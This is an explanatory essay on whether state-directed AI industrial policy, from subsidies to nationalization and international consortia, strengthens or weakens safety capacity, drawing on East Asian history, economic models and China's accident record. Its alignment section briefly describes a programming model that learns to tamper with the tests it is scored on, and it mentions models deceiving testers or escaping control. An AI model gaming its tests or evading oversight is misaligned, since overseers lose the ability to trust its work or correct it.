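# Whether state-directed AI industrial policy strengthens or weakens safety capacity

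## What state direction and safety capacity mean

State-directed industrial policy is government action that steers investment toward chosen technologies through plans, credit, subsidies, procurement, equity stakes or ownership. Governments once used it to build railways, steel mills and shipyards, and many now use it for artificial intelligence (AI). Safety capacity is the ability to prevent harm from a technology. It requires people and money for safety work, ways to test the technology, authority to stop dangerous work, and ways to report problems. People who study AI policy disagree about whether state direction increases or reduces a country's safety capacity. A government has money, legal force and some reason to worry about harm to its citizens, but officials whose careers depend on an industry may not want to hear that its product is dangerous.

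The disagreement now has practical consequences. China's 15th Five-Year Plan lists AI among the sectors that are to drive growth, and the US Genesis Mission puts national laboratories to work on AI for science. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump said that the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, noted that this gave him an unlikely ally in Senator Bernie Sanders, who is on the left of American politics. A month later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds 5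 percent of their equity. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) discusses the idea alongside the government's fast-growing portfolio of stakes in private companies.

Critics object for different reasons. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict of interest in a government regulating a company it partly owns. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects central management of AI altogether and notes that every big change in information technology has brought calls for it.

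### From guidance to a single project

*AI Nationalism(s)*, a 2024 essay collection from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, counts investment, regulation and government spending as AI industrial policy. Its cases range from tax credits to public supercomputers. It reports that governments that promote AI often regulate it weakly. The contributors chose which cases to cover, so this pattern can't show that promoting AI causes weak regulation.

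Ordered by how much of the decision passes from firms to government, the main tools look roughly like this:

1. Targets and guidance. Officials announce where the economy should go and press firms to follow. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson (1982), in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, describes how Japan made high-speed growth an explicit national goal with its Income-Doubling Plan of 1960.
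2. Subsidy and credit. South Korea reserved cheap foreign loans for favored firms in targeted industries. After inflation these firms paid less than nothing to borrow, according to The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990), an essay by the economist Alice Amsden.
3. Procurement. The government promises to be the customer. In China, procurement mandates help guarantee a minimum of demand for domestic AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend, as Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, explains.
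4. Equity stakes. The 5 percent plan for American AI companies belongs here.
5. Ownership. Taiwan's large state enterprises accounted for more than half of value added in manufacturing when the island began to industrialize, by Amsden's figures.
6. A single project. The government puts most of a country's effort under one direction, as the US Army did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. A centralized national AI program would do this for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

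This ordering follows legal form, which can be a misleading guide to how much control the state has. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) owned very little, but Johnson writes that until the late 1960s no foreign technology entered the country without its approval, and that its officials pushed foreign sellers to lower their royalties before any patent deal went through. A nonvoting 5 percent stake would probably give Washington less control than MITI had. For safety, the question is whether a tool lets officials change what a firm builds, when it releases the product, or who can withdraw it.

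### The developmental state

Most of what scholars know about state direction at its most successful comes from studies of postwar Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Johnson called Japan a developmental state, meaning one whose bureaucracy makes rapid industrial growth its main aim and guides private firms toward it. He contrasted it with the regulatory state, using the United States as his example. Japanese officials chose which industries should exist, while American regulators wrote the rules of competition and left that choice to the market. Johnson also distinguished Japan's approach from Soviet planning, in which state ownership had become a value in itself, upheld regardless of evidence that it was failing.

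Japanese firms stayed private, so the ministries needed a source of influence other than ownership, and much of it was financial. As late as 1972, Japanese corporations' own capital made up about 16 percent of the capital they used, compared with about 52 percent in the United States. Large firms borrowed the rest from banks that depended on the Bank of Japan, which was in practice an arm of the Ministry of Finance. This dependence made firms responsive to officials. The economic ministries recruited the best graduates of the best universities. These officials usually retired between 50 and 55, often into powerful jobs in private business, which is relevant to the risk of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise. *Institutions for industrial policy* (2026) describes a similar lead agency in South Korea, whose job, like MITI's, was to choose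 sectors and coordinate the ministries and firms involved.

*Asia's Next Giant* (Amsden 1989) focuses on what the South Korean government required in return for subsidies. Many governments subsidized industry, but Amsden argues that Turkey and India mostly gave the money away, while South Korea attached strict performance standards to it. Firms that enjoyed a protected home market also had to sell abroad, which economists call export discipline. Foreign buyers had no reason to please South Korean officials, so officials could use export sales to judge a firm by results it could not easily fake. They generally punished poor performers, even though, by Amsden's own account, corruption in handing out the subsidies was pervasive.

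The standard work on Taiwan is *Governing the Market*, by the political economist Robert Wade. The introduction to a later edition (Wade, 2003) describes industrial officials as "learning-directors" who found out what worked as they went. To attract investment, the state deliberately created above-market profits in activities it wanted, and then had to stop firms from simply living off those profits. Wade adds a political condition. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all had authoritarian governments or tightly limited democracies until late in the process, which kept groups seeking favors from blocking policy. In Taiwan and South Korea, the same limits restricted the journalists, unions and opposition politicians who might have reported harm.

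Many economists doubt that industrial policy deserves the credit for this growth. The World Bank concluded in 1993 that policies favoring particular industries in East Asia had generally not worked. Wade replies that the Bank made the interventions look slight by averaging prices over eight economies, including free-trading Hong Kong and Singapore. In the Bank's own data, prices in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were further from world levels between 1976 and 1985 than prices in India or Brazil. This is good evidence that these states intervened more than the Bank suggested, but it doesn't show that intervention caused the growth, and Wade claims only that the policies were too important to ignore. Results also varied within Japan. *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) compared the country's efforts in aircraft, petrochemicals and mainframe computers and found that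 some succeeded and others failed.

This history is also hard to apply to frontier AI, because Amsden's late industrializers grew by learning to use technology that others had invented. An official planning a steel mill could visit foreign mills and find out how they broke down, but nobody can do that for a model more capable than any before it. Johnson's assessment gives some reason for worry, since he thought the Japanese system was strong on routine problems and the American one was stronger when a problem was unfamiliar or of unknown size.

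China shares these states' ambition but has a different political system. The Communist Party appoints the leading officials of ministries, provinces and the largest state firms, and it keeps party committees inside many private ones. No elected opposition can replace it. State firms run the electricity grid and the main telecommunications networks, on which every data center depends. But the system is less centralized than it looks from abroad. Yu sums it up with an official slogan, that government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Provincial and municipal governments compete to attract talent and invest in favored sectors, and firms compete using the power lines and computing hubs that the state has planned. So a Chinese AI company may answer to a city that wants growth, a central ministry that wants domestic chips, and a party that wants control. These aims can conflict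 when someone finds a fault.

### Four parts of safety capacity

A railway signal might show green while a train is still standing on the track ahead. Four different weaknesses could let this error cause a crash.

The railway may lack people and money. It has cut its maintenance crews, and nobody has inspected the signal in a year, so the fault goes unnoticed. Or the crews may be large and well paid but have poor tests. Their routine check confirms that the lamp lights up but not that its color matches the state of the track, so the faulty signal passes every time.

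Suppose instead that the inspector does find the fault, but only the operations manager can close the line, and the manager's bonus depends on punctuality. The trains may keep running because the inspector lacks the authority to stop them. Channels for bad news can also fail, even when everything else is sound. Suppose a driver notices the signal behaving oddly and tells the depot, but a supervisor leaves it out of the weekly summary because faults make the depot look bad. The inspector never hears about the problem, despite having the skill, the equipment and the power to close the line.

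Error correction is the process by which people notice a fault, report it, act on it and keep it from recurring. Strength in one of these steps does little to make up for weakness in another. Doubling the inspection budget would not have helped the driver whose report stopped at the depot. A large safety budget alone is therefore poor evidence that a country or a company is safe.

In AI, the people are researchers and engineers, and much of the money goes to computing power. The tests are evaluations, in which testers check a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before and after its release. Authority to stop means that someone can halt a training run, delay a release or withdraw a model already in use. Channels for bad news include incident reports, outside auditors and legal protection for employees who speak up. State direction could strengthen some of these while weakening others.

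### Alignment, oversight and who pays

Two kinds of safety work are particular to AI. The first, alignment, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern model instead of writing out its behavior line by line. Training adjusts a vast number of internal values so that the model's outputs score better on some measure, but the measure never quite captures what the developers want. For example, if they score a programming model by whether its code passes a set of tests, training can produce a model that tampers with the tests.

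Oversight covers the means by which people check, correct or stop an AI system or its developer. Engineers provide it when they review a model's actions, and so do AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Oversight would matter less if people could reliably verify that a model was well aligned, but nobody can yet, so alignment and oversight are both needed.

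Private firms do pay for some of this, because customers will leave if a model ignores instructions. Firms have less reason to fix rare faults that would mostly hurt other people. Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The company is worth $100 billion and cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If a fix costs $300 million, it is worthwhile for society but not for shareholders who count only their own money. Competition further weakens the incentive, because a company that delays a release to fix the flaw may lose customers to one that doesn't. And if the fix comes out of research that the company publishes, its rivals get it free.

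The calculation leaves out courts, insurers, reputation and employees' consciences, which all push companies to do more safety work than it implies. But it still shows which safety work a market is likely to undersupply, and therefore where state direction could improve most on the market.

### Quality, accidents and harm to third parties

"Safe" covers three things with very different historical records. Product quality is whether a product does what the buyer paid for. Accident safety is whether it fails in ways that injure its users or the workers who make it. Harm to third parties falls on people who neither bought nor made the product. An AI coding assistant that writes clumsy programs has a quality problem. If it deletes a customer's records, that is an accident. If it helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the patients are third parties.

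Buyers discover poor quality quickly and go elsewhere. They also care about accidents, but a serious accident may be so rare that years of trouble-free use prove little about safety. Third parties aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere and must depend on courts, regulators, elections or the press.

The East Asian record shows this division. Amsden studied more than thirty big South Korean businesses and some small Taiwanese machine-tool makers over almost ten years, and found generally impressive performance on physical measures such as reject rates and wasted material. In the same essay, she calls the region's labor repressed and its pollution extreme. Foreign customers, who could send back bad steel, had no reason to complain about air pollution around the mill.

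Japan shows that such neglect need not be permanent. According to Johnson, the country kept pursuing growth long after its severe environmental damage was widely known, because a system built around one national goal is slow to respond to anything outside it. He judged that once the government made pollution a priority in the 1970s, it dealt with the problem more effectively than the United States did.

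## The case that state direction strengthens safety

Supporters of state direction argue that a government can pay for safety work that markets undersupply and can wait years for results. It can also make a company disclose faults, hold it to the same standard as everyone else, and order it to stop, none of which a rival company can do. Supporters argue that if AI is as dangerous as many of its developers believe, someone must have these powers, and that only a state can have them.

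People who accept this reasoning want policies ranging from research grants to a world monopoly on advanced AI. Safety isn't the main motive for several of the best-known advocates.

### Safety research as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer can't easily stop anyone from using. A published method for catching a model that deceives its testers comes close to a pure public good, since rivals can use it without paying. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) extends the idea to the whole world. If this is right, governments also have a reason to let other governments pay for safety work.

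Much of this research also costs a lot before anyone knows whether it will work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites this upfront cost and the benefits that go to rivals as reasons to suspect that firms do too little exploratory safety research, and it calls public grants essential. It also describes a partly private substitute. If the law required AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, they would all have to pay into one pool, which could fund research that none of them would fund alone.

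*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formal model to show that the shortfall can arise even where customers care about safety. In the model, one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add more safety training before the agencies compete for travelers. An agency's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the penalty for errors that more data would prevent, and β sets how fast that penalty shrinks as N grows.

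The supplier's training raises N for every agency at once. But the supplier has to bargain for its fees and so collects only part of the benefit, which means it may spend less on training than would maximize either industry profit or market welfare. The agencies generally spend more than would maximize the industry's joint profit. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment in the model, though a strict one can cut profits enough to drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy studies everyday errors, such as wrong legal advice about a canceled booking, but not catastrophic risk, which many supporters of state direction worry about most.

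Reducing catastrophic risk from AI may require more money than any company can spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses a value of life that implies each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, provided the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile, even for people who place no value on future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, which no firm could recover from its customers.

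Some useful safety research needs far less money than the rest. Respondents to the *Expert Survey* (2025) on AI reliability and security counted a research area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. Other areas, such as supply chain security, scored high on importance but low on tractability, and may need the large, long-term investment that governments usually provide.

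However, public money could displace private effort. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) supports a large international safety project but warns that it might lead the top labs to do less safety research themselves, and might spread techniques that also have dangerous uses. To reduce these risks, the paper proposes giving the labs' safety researchers joint appointments at the project, choosing its members carefully and guarding its information. Joint appointments would keep the labs involved, but companies might still question why they should pay for work the state already funds.

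### Disclosure, common standards and the power to halt

A government can demand records that a company would rather keep private. Officials may not understand everything they receive, but some of the most important facts take little expertise to check. For example, computing power comes from hardware that can be counted, and cloud companies already track how much of it their customers use. A government can also help protect dangerous models from theft, which matters for safety because thieves can use a stolen model without its safeguards. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the highest level of protection, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, requires secure sites and counterintelligence support that only a government can provide.

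A common standard removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, at least within one country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes this disadvantage. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects that markets discover what works by trying many things, while bureaucracies are good at preserving whatever exists. A bad standard would indeed spread one mistake across an industry. This objection applies less to a minimum standard than to a detailed one, because firms may still do more than the minimum requires.

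The power to halt matters most if the danger is severe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute and that companies must slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had voluntarily taken toward them. Such voluntary steps do not bind other companies, and antitrust law limits what rivals may agree to do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the commercial race but asks why the company winning that race should set the pace, especially when it is about to sell shares to the public.

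The case that state direction strengthens safety assumes a government that wants safety, but a government can also try to remove a limit that a private firm is defending. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide power over private industry for national security.

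Supporters of public control argue that citizens can vote out a reckless government but not a reckless chief executive. This is a serious point about who should decide in the long run, but elections are a weaker safeguard if a dangerous model arrives between them or if voters prefer cheaper and faster AI.

### Ackerman, Sanders and public ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column published on October 30, 2026, national security journalist Spencer Ackerman bluntly calls for state ownership. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Because outsiders can't see into the labs, he writes, they can't tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators step in only if a model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than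 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, though a threshold for blocking a release doesn't permit all harm below it. It is still fair to ask why a company should help set that threshold.

Some readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out. He reposted the column as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), with a new introduction insisting that the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and proposes using the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had turned to eight months earlier.

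Ackerman had already examined the law's limits in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars in November 2025. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and a year later Congress declined to renew the part of the act that let presidents requisition property. Ackerman concedes that the act as it stands may not allow outright nationalization. He proposes waiting until the companies need rescuing, then using the government's bargaining power to take control. His stated purpose is to defend democracy against a small class of billionaires. The essay hardly discusses safety in the engineering sense, though the 2026 column emphasizes the danger much more.

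Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 18, 2026, would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). An Associated Press report in Newsday puts the threshold at $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their voting rights to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill had no other official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it (Fortune, 2026).

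In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says that Americans need the ability to slow AI down, and half the votes would be a strong means of doing so. But he gives only one sentence to the fear that AI could escape human control. Most of the essay is about who gets the wealth and who makes the decisions. His models are the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, and a 5 percent dividend on the expected $7 trillion would pay each American a little over $1,000 a year. Voters would notice if a commission put those payments at risk by ordering a long halt.

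The left is divided over nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) contends that the government should go further than Sanders proposes. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) counters that employers want AI to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that a change of owner won't alter this. The same objection applies to accidents, because a public company that inherits the old product, staff and release schedule will also inherit their faults.

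In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning the companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them, with data centers run like water or electricity utilities. Congress would oversee the work, and the public could limit training runs according to their costs and benefits. Schneier and Sanders consider the pursuit of AI that can replace people fanciful, so they worry about AI being used for profit rather than escaping control. They also want to keep the labs' engineers, but cutting pay to civil-service levels and letting anyone who objects leave would make that difficult.

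### One laboratory for many countries

Other proposals would create a new institution, such as a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva where many governments share machines that none would buy alone. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted shared results, scientists from many disciplines and money for ambitious basic research. Safety became a goal later, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists several versions of the proposal, including one that would exist only to improve people's understanding and control of AI systems. It also gives an economic reason for concentrating development. If every additional developer brings large fixed costs for safety and security, one site may be cheaper to make safe than ten.

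A safety laboratory can study leading AI models without owning the companies that build them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would have its own computing power and engineers and would study the leading developers' models by agreement with them. Such an arrangement is also the usual answer to the complaint that officials lack expertise, because the state supplies the money and computers while scientists choose the experiments. It works only if scientists join and the companies keep sharing their models.

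*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a far more drastic step, an international consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Member states would order cloud companies to block any outside training run above a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations. The consortium's researchers would first try to build provably safe models that matched existing ones. They would move slowly on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop building and wait for a breakthrough. A company with investors and rivals would find that rule very hard to keep. *Taking control* (2023) places MAGIC in a wider package with a global cap on computing power,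 so that the consortium would have no rivals to race.

Hausenloy and his coauthors acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. Better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, so the threshold would have to keep falling. Putting all the safety research in one place could slow it down, so they offer a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. They had little evidence that safer designs would work. They also set aside whether governments would ever agree to such a ban, which will be the main objection for most readers.

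### China's doctrine of development and security

Chinese officials also favor a strong role for the state, but for a different reason. Party documents call for planning development and security together, and the Five-Year Plan that began in 2021 devoted a separate part to the idea. The main text for AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government agencies issued in 2023. Article 3 commits the state to weighing development and security equally. The reasoning is that a backward country is insecure and that an unsafe technology will eventually set development back. On this view, planners should consider both from the start, instead of letting companies build first and regulating them after something goes wrong.

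This idea is appealing and doesn't depend on public ownership, since the 2023 measures also govern private companies. The difficulty is that *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Article 4 forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system and also requires providers to prevent discrimination. Officials could meet this standard while neglecting the risk that a model escapes human control. A defender of the doctrine can reply that a state which already plans for security can add that risk to its list and make every ministry act on it, but that depends on whether the leadership considers it a threat.

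### Which premises need ownership

Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of public ownership distribute AI's gains and which strengthen oversight. Most of the case that state direction strengthens safety does not depend on public ownership. Governments can fund research through grants and pass laws that require disclosure, set standards and authorize an official to halt a training run. Protecting models from foreign spies does require state powers, but *AI Security Priorities* describes even this as a partnership with private firms.

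A regulator could go as far as redirecting a lab's resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that devotes 50 percent of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The regulator owns nothing, but it can move computing power into safety as long as customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress, and no new capability arrives more than 12 months late. In the model, taking computing power from customers, and taking more of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower.

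Those percentages depend on assumptions about risk that nobody can yet check, so they are not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing how cuts in computing power affect research speed. In its baseline, research speed varies with the square root of computing power, so a lab that loses half its computing power still does research at about 71 percent of its former speed. A regulator who wants to slow a lab substantially would therefore have to make a large cut to its computing power.

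Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but as Gan also points out, outsiders find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research, and some work is both. This is the weak point, because a lab ordered to spend more on safety could relabel what it already does. Ownership has a real advantage here, since an owner with its own managers inside the lab would have a better chance of catching the relabeling. Resident inspectors, like those at American nuclear power plants, might provide most of the same benefit.

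Ownership can also let a government act faster than it could through the law. Thierer reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar stake in an AI company might let officials block a release without waiting for a court, although in Illinois they used the stake to keep an operation going rather than to stop one.

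## The case that state direction weakens safety

The U.S. Steel plant is a small example of what critics of state direction fear. A government with a share in an enterprise may want to keep it going for reasons that have little to do with whether it should continue. Critics disagree about why state direction would make AI more dangerous. Some blame governments that hide their disasters, and others blame governments that regulate what they also fund and buy. An older worry is that leaders can't bring themselves to cancel a project that carries the nation's prestige. These arguments apply to different countries and different tools, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

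### Disaster amnesia in China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, May 30, 2023) that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. Both then worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Drexel and Kelley argue that the United States learns to be careful because accidents reach the news, the public gets angry and legislators respond, as Ohio's did after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed there in February 2023. In China, they write, the government suppresses news of disasters it has handled badly and routinely falsifies death tolls. When a scandal does get out, officials punish scapegoats, announce reforms and let the matter drop. Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia". Their examples are toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and the 2011 high-speed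 train collision near Wenzhou, after which the authorities buried the wreckage. They argue that the public stays optimistic because it doesn't remember such disasters. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents expected AI's benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

They also describe how officials hide bad news during a disaster because reporting it could cost them their jobs, which lets the problem grow. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed reports that the blood trade was spreading HIV. At least a million people caught the virus, and many of the officials were later promoted. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million on a public health system designed to prevent another cover-up, but still lost critical weeks when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. The COVID-19 case is the most troubling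 for AI because China had paid for the people and the tests, and bad news still wasn't reported in time.

Finally, they argue that a country trying to catch up takes more risks than the leading country. They cite the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's forced industrialization drive, in which an estimated 30 million people starved, and the rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, when a rocket hit a Chinese town.

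The article lists failures but doesn't count comparable accidents elsewhere or Chinese reforms that worked. Coal mine reform seems to have worked. About 4,500 people died in Chinese mines in 2006 and 3,200 in 2008, a fall of 29 percent, according to International Coal News. The government closed 1,054 small mines in 2008 alone. World Coal's *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low* credits tighter rules and thousands of closures with bringing the official figures down over the years. China Services Info's *China records huge drop in major accidents and fatalities* (2025) reports that officials counted 19,600 deaths in workplace accidents of all kinds in 2024, 7.6 percent fewer than the year before.

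These are official numbers from a government accused of falsifying such numbers, so the true improvement is uncertain. The problem also persists. China Daily's *China prosecutors chart work on workplace safety violations* (2026) reports that Chinese prosecutors charged 16,648 people with workplace safety offenses between January 2023 and June 2026 and acknowledged that some companies still put production first. Even so, "reform fades" is too strong as a general rule, because it fits disasters that embarrass the leadership better than dangers the leadership has decided to fight.

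In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* (2023), Kelley said that relatively few people in China were speaking out about AI's dangers and that whistleblowers had essentially no protection. Her first point is now out of date. By August 2024, safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, according to Sheehan's *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024). Prominent Chinese experts then helped set up a national AI safety body, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest call a pivotal moment in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). In 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Kelley's second point may well still hold, because Xi's speech doesn't protect engineers who report faults.

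Drexel has largely kept to his view. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), he and Caleb Withers wrote of the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China. A year later, in *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel acknowledged China's regulations but still thought the country's safety culture was probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he again ranks American companies well ahead of Chinese ones on ethics and safety, but now adds that the American efforts are often "only window dressing".

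In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West object to how people use such arguments. They cite Drexel and Kelley's article among writings that invoke a race with China, and they argue that this race has become an excuse for dropping safety standards that engineers built up during the Cold War. This is a little unfair to the 2023 article, in which Drexel and Kelley urged American companies to improve their own safety work. It applies better to Drexel's later advice that the United States extend its lead as far as possible and talk less about risks. Neither criticism is about the evidence on blood, SARS or Wuhan.

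### State direction or authoritarian rule?

Even if Drexel and Kelley are right about China, they may not have shown much about industrial policy, because China has both state direction and authoritarian rule, and a country can have either without the other. State direction concerns who steers investment, while authoritarian rule concerns whether citizens can criticize the people in charge and remove them.

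Several of Drexel and Kelley's cases involve little or no state direction. He Jiankui, the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies, worked in secret and was not following a state plan, and toothpaste is not a strategic industry. The satellite rush and the Great Leap Forward are much better examples, and the Great Leap shows how state direction and authoritarian rule can combine. Planners had farmers melt down their tools to make steel, which damaged the harvest. Officials then hid the early signs of trouble, which state direction gave them a reason to do and authoritarian rule made possible. By Drexel and Kelley's own account, this cover-up turned a bad harvest into mass starvation.

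Democracies with ambitious state programs also have accidents. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. NASA, a government agency, had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights and had grown used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance", a process that *Disaster Incubation* describes as a group gradually coming to accept or overlook certain risks. Within weeks, a presidential commission was questioning NASA's managers on television, which Chernobyl's managers never had to face. Despite this scrutiny, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and investigators found many of the same habits. Elections and a free press didn't prevent the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan either.

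The pandemic allows a rough test of authoritarian rule by itself, because every government faced the same virus. *Who Manipulates Data During Pandemics?* (2020) gives two reasons why autocrats might conceal more: they now justify their rule largely by their performance, so bad figures hurt them, and their control of information makes figures easier to distort. *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data* (2020) looked for signs of this by measuring how far each country's daily counts differed from a seven-day average. Real counts vary from day to day, so a very smooth series is suspicious.

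The evidence on deaths is weaker. *Blessing or Curse of Democracy?* (2021) found good reason to distrust authoritarian countries' official counts, but concluded only that democracies may have done slightly better at preventing deaths. *Political Regime and COVID 19 death rate* (2021) found no apparent difference in death rates between regime types. So authoritarian governments seem more likely to hide harm, but it is much less clear that their countries suffer more of it. Hiding harm also causes further harm, because engineers abroad can't fix a fault in their own systems if nobody tells them about it.

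Rivalry could also explain corner-cutting under any type of regime, since a frightened democracy could cut corners as an autocracy might. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* warns that Beijing might cut corners on safety if it came to see American leadership in AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival.

### Partner, funder, regulator and customer

Wayne Crews and Adam Thierer, by contrast, criticize state direction itself, mainly in the United States. In Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* (2026), Crews attacks an OpenAI proposal for a new industrial policy. He calls such schemes "misalignment by design", meaning that mixing government with business will make AI serve politicians. This is different from the engineering problem of a model that pursues the wrong goal. In Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Industrial Policy Schemes Create “Misalignment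 by Design”*, he attributes this political influence to a government acting as partner, funder, regulator and customer at once.

A regulator who wanted to delay a state-backed model for six months would be in conflict with other parts of the government. The officials who funded the model have promised results, the agency that ordered it wants delivery, and the treasury's shares would lose value. All of them work for the same president as the regulator. A private company also has people who want to release the model, but they don't appoint the regulator.

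Money is probably the weakest of these pressures. Suppose Washington owned 5 percent of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and a safety delay cut the company's value by a tenth. The government would lose $5 billion on paper, less than a thousandth of annual federal spending of about $7 trillion. Broken promises and dissatisfied military leaders would probably matter more. The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic to drop its limits on military use supports Crews here, but it also shows that the government could apply this pressure as a customer, without owning shares.

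An opinion piece in The Hill, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, cites the older example of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program after the Second World War and put bombs ahead of electricity. This is fair evidence that a government's needs as a customer shape a technology, but not that the reactors were less safe.

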